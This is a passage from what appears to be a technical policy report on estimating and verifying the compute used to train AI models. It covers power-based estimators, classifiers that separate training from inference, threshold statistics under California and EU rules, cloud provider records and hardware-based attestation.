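When two inputs move together, a linear fit has trouble separating their effects on energy use, so its constants depend on chance patterns in the calibration set and are less accurate on new workloads. The crude conversion from active time to bytes adds error too. In the H100 example, memory and arithmetic together take 1.275 joules per trillion operations. If another workload moved twice as much data per operation, an estimator that ignored memory would be only 12% too high. An inaccurate memory reading could easily cause as much error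 as leaving memory out.

The relationship may also be nonlinear. *FinGraV* (2024) found that a heavy matrix multiplication made a GPU's power management lower the clock speed, which can change the energy per operation. A neural network can represent such effects, which may be why it did better with the same readings. But it also received duration and ratios as inputs, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

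Memory readings could be more useful in reinforcement learning. In the earlier 64-row multiplication, which resembles text generation, the chip performs only 62 operations per byte. At 40 joules per terabyte, memory would use 0.65 joules per trillion operations instead of 0.15. A power-only estimator calibrated on the H100 example would then overestimate compute by 39%, and the extra overhead of slower work would increase the error. The Chicago experiments did not include such workloads.

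### What short runs on random tokens leave untested

A GPU's power depends partly on the numbers it multiplies. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites measurements on an A100 in which multiplying matrices of random values drew 67% more power than multiplying matrices of the same size with fixed values. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) attributes such differences more to how much the values change from one row or column to the next than to the values themselves. The numbers can also affect running time. When the Olmo-core researchers replaced random parameters with zeros on a B300, NVIDIA's successor to the B200, a large multiplication took 19.4 milliseconds instead of 24.7.

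Zeros and fixed values are extreme cases that don't resemble a real model's parameters. But a model trained briefly on random tokens has almost nothing to learn, so its parameters probably stay close to their random starting values, while months of training on real text may give them a different pattern. If arithmetic on the fully trained parameters took 10% less energy, the estimate would be 10% too low. The experiments do not show whether such a difference exists or which way it would go.

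Short runs also leave out the stoppages, pipeline waiting and traffic between servers that occur in a large cluster. A waiting chip may draw more than its idle power, and the estimator would count the extra power as arithmetic. All the V100 workloads ran on the same two GPUs in the same number format, so the 10.4% error applies to new model shapes on an already calibrated machine. The error for a different type of chip, or for thousands of chips, is unknown.

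### An estimate from a facility's power

An outsider who knows only a facility's power has to replace the separate energy costs with a single assumption about each chip. If P is the power of the computing equipment and p the power per chip, including its share of the server and network, there are P/p chips, and the hardware formula becomes

C = (P/p) × L × H × U.

Suppose a data centre's computing equipment draws 100 megawatts for 90 days, and all of it is H100s training one model. At 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, that supplies about 71,400 of them. With 7.776 million seconds, a dense 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s and 40% utilisation,

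71,400 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

This is the coarsest form of the energy estimator. Dividing 1,400 watts by 40% of 989 teraFLOP/s gives 3.5 joules per trillion useful operations. That is three times the illustrative figure for arithmetic alone, because it also includes the energy used by everything else in the rack.

Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

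| Changed assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Utilisation is 30% | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Utilisation is 50% | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Each H100 accounts for 0.88 kW | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| The site draws 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, and the 100 MW is for the whole site | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| The run lasted 60 days | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Half the chips did other work | 1.1 × 10^26 |
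| Training used 8-bit arithmetic, at 30% of the 8-bit peak | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| The chips are GB200s, at 2.09 kW and 2.53 times the H100's peak speed | 3.7 × 10^26 |

The 1.4-kilowatt figure is based on the maximum power of NVIDIA's eight-GPU server. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* estimates that a server with four H100s draws up to 3,520 watts, or 0.88 kilowatts per GPU. That figure is too low for a complete cluster because it excludes peripherals, but it shows that server design affects power per GPU. Satellite and purchase evidence can help identify the chips. If utilisation were 30% and a quarter of the chips were on other work, the result would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

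Actual power consumption is better evidence than the capacity of the grid connection, partly because errors in power and utilisation can offset each other. Suppose the chips were stopped for 20% of the time and drew 0.6 kilowatts each while stopped, compared with 1.4 while running. Average utilisation falls from 40% to 32%, but average power per chip also falls, to 1.24 kilowatts, so a measured 100 megawatts implies about 80,600 chips instead of 71,400. The compute estimate therefore falls by 10%, half as much as utilisation. An hourly record could also help estimate the length of the training run by showing long stoppages and the dates when the load began and ended.

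### Telling training from inference

Total power cannot show what the chips were working on. In the facility example, the same 100 megawatts could serve users' requests and contribute nothing to training. More detailed readings can distinguish training from inference because training has a pattern that inference lacks. After the forward and backward passes, the chips update the parameters. Memory bandwidth should limit this update, so power drops briefly before the next step begins.

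Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop GPU to the B200. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to decide first whether a job was AI work and then whether it was training. From 30-second recordings, it distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training, so in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs that ran only inference, it would wrongly flag about 300 GPUs.

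When trained on one type of data-centre GPU and tested on another, the classifier was always more than 90% accurate. Disguised training was harder to recognise. When the kind of disguise was not in its training data, the classifier was right 92% of the time on average but only 43% of the time in the hardest case. It caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several GPUs at once. Such training is more relevant to large models, but the largest test had eight GPUs. All these results assume that nobody has tampered with the readings.

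A probe on the power cable measures current without relying on the chip's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one to the supply of a single H200 and made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier was 97% accurate at distinguishing training, inference and non-AI work for models that weren't in its training data. The probe responds only to currents that vary at least 34 times a second, so its recordings can be used to classify work but not to measure the average power that the energy estimator needs.

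An inspector can also check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200 while it was idle or running inference, and trained a detector on those recordings to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained training, although it had seen no examples of training. But if the reference recordings themselves contain training, the detector can miss later training without any sign of a fault. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 chips would produce about 1,900 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

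If a classifier shows that only half the chip-hours went to training, the facility estimate falls to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Reinforcement learning complicates this step because generating and assessing responses uses only forward passes and looks like inference. In the earlier GRPO example, a classifier that labelled these stages as inference would leave out 40% of the operations, although the Commission's rules seem to count at least the generation. To classify that work correctly, an inspector would have to know how the responses were used afterwards, which a power reading cannot show.

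## Comparing the estimate with a threshold

Suppose an outsider estimates that a training run took 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold of 10^26. The true figure could still be above the threshold. The right response depends on how large the error could be and on whether the estimate will be used to prompt an inquiry, check a developer's declaration or support a penalty.

### The chance that a run is over the threshold

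The hardware formula multiplies its inputs, so it makes sense to treat its error as a factor. A common assumption is that the natural logarithm of the estimate follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the logarithm of the true value, with standard deviation σ. A σ of 0.35 is about the combined error in the earlier example with uncertain chips, duration and utilisation. It means that the estimate and the true figure are within a factor of 1.42 of each other about two thirds of the time. For a threshold T,

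P(true figure > T) = 1 − Φ(ln(T/estimate)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For an estimate of 8 × 10^25, ln(10/8)/0.35 is 0.64, and the chance that the run exceeded 10^26 is 26%.

That result assumes that estimates are too high as often as they are too low, and that large and small runs were equally plausible before the estimate. But small runs are more common. If the number of runs above a given size halves whenever the size doubles, the chance falls from 26% to 16%.

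### Where to set the cutoff

A verifier who wants to miss at most 5% of runs that are exactly at the threshold has to investigate every estimate above

cutoff = T × e^(−1.645σ).

The cutoff is 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP with σ = 0.35 and 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP with σ = 0.10. The table gives the chance that a run leads to an investigation.

| True compute (FLOP) | σ = 0.35, cutoff 5.6 × 10^25 | σ = 0.10, cutoff 8.5 × 10^25 |
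|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 | 17% | Under 0.1% |
| 6 × 10^25 | 57% | Under 0.1% |
| 8 × 10^25 | 84% | 28% |
| 10^26 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The first three rows show false alarms. Suppose that 30 runs exceed 10^26 FLOP and that smaller runs are more common in the way just described. The verifier would then investigate about 27 runs that were below the threshold if σ = 0.35, and about six if σ = 0.10. In both cases it would miss, on average, fewer than one of the 30 runs above the threshold.

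A σ of 0.10 is optimistic. Even on a calibrated machine, the best estimator in the V100 experiment had a median error of 10.4%, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.15 and a cutoff of 7.8 × 10^25.

A small σ also gives false confidence if the estimates have an uncorrected bias. If every estimate is 15% too low on top of its random error, the share of runs at the threshold that the verifier misses rises from 5% to 12% with σ = 0.35, and to 49% with σ = 0.10. The rise is larger with the smaller σ because the cutoff is closer to the threshold, so the bias uses up almost all of the margin between them.

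### What accuracy each use needs

An estimate needs the least accuracy when it is used to prompt an inquiry, because a false alarm does little harm if the inquiry starts with a question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive inspection, a temporary shutdown of clusters, and partial penalties. A σ of 0.35 is adequate for a request for clarification. Even 0.70 might be adequate, although it would increase the false alarms in the example from 27 to about 90.

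Checking a declared figure is harder, because the verifier also has to allow for honest error by the developer. If the true total may be up to 30% above the declared one, as the European Commission permits, and the verifier accepts a 5% chance of wrongly questioning a developer at that limit, an estimate is suspicious only above

1.3 × e^(1.645σ) × declared figure.

Suppose a developer declares 6 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that took 1.2 × 10^26. With σ = 0.35, the verifier would question the declaration only if the estimate were above 1.4 × 10^26, which would happen about a third of the time. With σ = 0.10, the limit is 9.2 × 10^25, and the verifier would almost always notice the understatement. To catch a developer who declares half the true figure, the verifier needs a σ of about 0.15 for a success rate of nine in ten.

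A declaration that describes the workload can help the verifier reach that accuracy, because a true description removes much of the uncertainty about a closed cluster. The AI Act also requires providers to document the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, suggests that a regulator could use the energy figure to make its own estimate. But the provider also supplies this figure, so the regulator would still miss a false declaration if the energy figure had been falsified to match.

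The chip-hour check described earlier can also make an honest developer with inefficient software look suspicious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests reducing these false alarms by modelling the best utilisation achievable in practice, instead of using a large overestimate, and by helping the developer reach that level.

Proving a violation requires much more accuracy. Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the verifier wants at most a 0.1% chance of accusing a developer whose run was exactly at the limit. With σ = 0.35, the estimate would have to exceed 2.9 × 10^26. A run of twice the limit would produce an estimate that high only 13% of the time. With σ = 0.10, an estimate above 1.4 × 10^26 would be enough.

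These figures also assume that the bell curve describes rare, large errors correctly, and existing tests include too few cases to show that. RAPID-LLM, for example, was tested on 124 cases. If a tool made no large errors in that many tests, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 2.4% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. An estimate from a performance model can therefore justify a search for proof, but the proof itself would have to come from records, inspections or witnesses.

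### When a provider can foresee crossing the threshold

Under the AI Act, crossing the threshold is not a violation, but failing to notify the Commission is. The two-week deadline runs from the time the provider knows that a model will cross the threshold, so a regulator would also need to establish when that was. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes how the provider's knowledge develops:

| Stage | Usual timing | What the provider knows |
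|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | The most compute it will have, and an approximate parameter count |
| Architecture design | 1 to 3 months before | The architecture and the amount of training data |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | A more reliable compute estimate, based on tests |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the chips assigned |
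| Training | Usually lasts 2 to 6 months | The actual speed, and at the end the total |

The study recommends notification when the provider commits its resources, because the estimate is then fairly certain and most of the computing has not yet happened. Its lead times are inconsistent, though. The summary says providers know one to three weeks before training but also recommends a first notification three to four weeks before. If a developer keeps updating a model without a clear start or end, the study suggests tying notification to the decision to adopt a training plan that will exceed the threshold within a set period.

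By the time the provider commits its resources, it should be able to report the type and number of chips, the expected utilisation, the number format, and the shortest and longest planned durations. With this information, a regulator could run a performance model before training starts to estimate the chip-hours and power required.

An outsider who doesn't know the developer's training plan may find out too late that a run will cross a threshold. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day in 16-bit arithmetic. A training run using all of them would pass the European threshold on the third day and the Californian one after about a month.

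### From a cluster's compute to a model's

A threshold applies to a model, but the hardware method measures the compute of a cluster. Suppose one site performed 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another 5 × 10^25. If both sites trained the same model, its total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above California's threshold, but if they trained different models, both models are below it. A single site could also perform 2 × 10^26 FLOP but divide it equally among eight models, so that each used only 2.5 × 10^25, well below the threshold.

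Splitting a run among several sites can also keep the estimates below the cutoff. With σ = 0.35, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at one site has a 98% chance of prompting an inquiry. If the developer divides it equally among three sites, and the verifier assesses each separately with independent errors, the chance of at least one inquiry falls to 42%.

A performance model cannot determine which operations belong to which AI model, because its result is the same whether the chips start from random parameters or continue a run from another site. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a group of chips that could use the same compute for one large run, several small ones or serving users. The total is therefore only an upper bound for any one of these jobs. Monitoring each GPU does not solve this if several jobs share a GPU. According to *Training Compute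 Thresholds*, separating the jobs would require dedicated hardware for each, which might slow communication between them.

Network traffic can reveal that two sites are training a model together. If they exchange two-byte gradients for 405 billion parameters after every six-second training step, each sends the other about 135 GB per second. Synchronising only once every hundred steps would reduce the average to 1.35 GB per second, which is easier to overlook. A developer could also run part of the training at one site and then the rest at the other, which requires moving the saved training state only once. For a model of this size, that state is about 8 terabytes and would fit on a few drives.

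### The method's place in a verification system

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four tasks: checking that developers describe their declared uses of compute accurately, checking that those uses comply with the rules, finding large undeclared uses of declared clusters, and finding undeclared clusters.

A performance model can help check declared uses by showing whether the claimed chips could have done the claimed work in the claimed time. It cannot show that this work produced the declared model. To check that, the study proposes re-running random segments of the training on secure chips and comparing the results with those the developer saved, although a developer might be able to fake results that pass. These checks help establish compliance with a compute limit, but rules about dangerous capabilities or prohibited data require separate tests.

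The method is most useful for finding undeclared uses of declared clusters, where the verifier can apply the same chip-hour accounting. The verifier could also compare power and data traffic over time with the pattern that each declared job should produce, and count only the chip-hours that match. This could catch a developer whose software is more efficient than the verifier assumed, but the developer might compress a job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its usual pattern.

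A developer could also understate its compute by exploiting readings that fit several workloads. In an example from the study, one server can perform 100 operations in job A or 200 in job B, while another can perform 200 in A or 100 in B. The developer claims to have run A on the first and B on the second, for a total of 200 operations, but it actually did the reverse and performed 400. The verifier can counter this by rejecting any declared assignment if swapping the jobs would have yielded more operations.

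This accounting has to be more accurate for larger clusters. In a year, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. If the verifier can account for only 90% of that, the remaining 10% is enough for an undeclared run above California's threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore considers outside sensors most suitable where a small undeclared share is not a major concern.

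Finding undeclared clusters requires different evidence, such as satellite images, inspections or records that track chips from the factory onward. A performance model helps only once someone has found the cluster. This limits what better estimates can achieve, because a developer who wants to hide a run will choose the option least likely to be detected. If the verifier finds 95% of undeclared runs on known clusters but only 30% of hidden clusters, the developer will build a hidden cluster and have a 70% chance of escaping detection.

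### What cloud providers already know

A company that rents out chips already has much of the information an outsider has to estimate. Its billing records include the hardware a customer requested and the hours of use, and Heim and colleagues consider these details very difficult or impossible for the customer to falsify. Providers also record power and network use to keep their clusters working, and some measure how busy each chip is. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, who said they often collect such data to understand and optimise their customers' workloads.

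Billing records would remove the uncertainty in the number of chips and the duration. In the earlier example, that leaves only the 25% error in utilisation, and the cutoff for an inquiry rises from 5.6 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A performance model could reduce the remaining error. Reading the chips' counters would be more direct, but it may require access to the customer's machines.

Heim and colleagues say that reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. Based on the H100's dense 16-bit peak, however, that many chips would perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations at that utilisation. About 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26, or 26,000 at 50% utilisation. A provider that examined only customers with at least 60,000 chips could miss runs well above the threshold.

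A customer could also train part of a model with one provider and continue with another. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the speed available to each customer as well as the total computation, so that a very fast cluster attracts attention even if the customer leaves before reaching the threshold. They also suggest that providers share information while protecting customers' privacy.

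Classifying the jobs is less reliable than counting chip-hours. In one test that Heim and colleagues cite, software identified AI workloads of ten model types with 95% accuracy. They warn that a 5% error rate may still be too high if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator. The jobs in such tests were also more uniform than real customers' work.

Provider records are least convincing when the developer owns the data centre or has close financial ties to the provider. Both may then benefit from a false report, so Heim and colleagues call for additional outside scrutiny. The EU also faces a legal obstacle because, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Access to their records would depend on foreign governments or voluntary cooperation.

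### Hardware that attests its own use

A more ambitious approach builds the accounting into the hardware. In *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a separate processor that monitors an accelerator, inside a tamper-evident enclosure.

In their design, every accelerator has a device on its network connection that counts the operations the chip has performed since it was switched on. When the chip sends data, the device attaches a list of all the chips that contributed to the data and the number of operations each had performed. The receiving device adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher count for those already on it. The sum of the counts on the list is the number of operations that could have contributed to the output, wherever the chips were.

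Keeping a separate count for each chip avoids double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips passed along a single running total, the first chip would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, whereas separate counts give the correct total of 3,000. A list of counts for a million chips takes up only about 30 megabytes.

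This would solve most of the attribution problem, but a developer could still bring in the results of an earlier run as if they were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor check such data, or that the hardware accept only data that is several months old. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27 FLOP by chaining runs together.

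The resulting count would still not match the legal definition exactly. It may include recomputation, which the European Commission excludes. It may also miss the work of chips whose results never reach another chip, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic data, even though the Commission counts rejected samples. If the device infers the number of operations from power use, an option Petrie and Aarne mention, the count would also have the errors of power-based estimates.

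Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027 and suggested adding parts to existing accelerators to save time. They estimated that if manufacturers instead integrated the system into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of that work to replace older ones in leading AI development.

| Method | Access it needs | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
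| Performance model with outside evidence | None to the cluster, but similar machines for calibration | Few, because the estimator infers the workload | Usable now for rough estimates |
| Cloud providers' records | Providers' cooperation or a legal duty | Customers' chip use and, in detailed records, clues about their methods | Billing data exist now, but job classification needs more testing |
| flexHEG | New or modified hardware on every accelerator | Potentially only a signed result, if the system is secure | A 2025 proposal that still required development and security testing |
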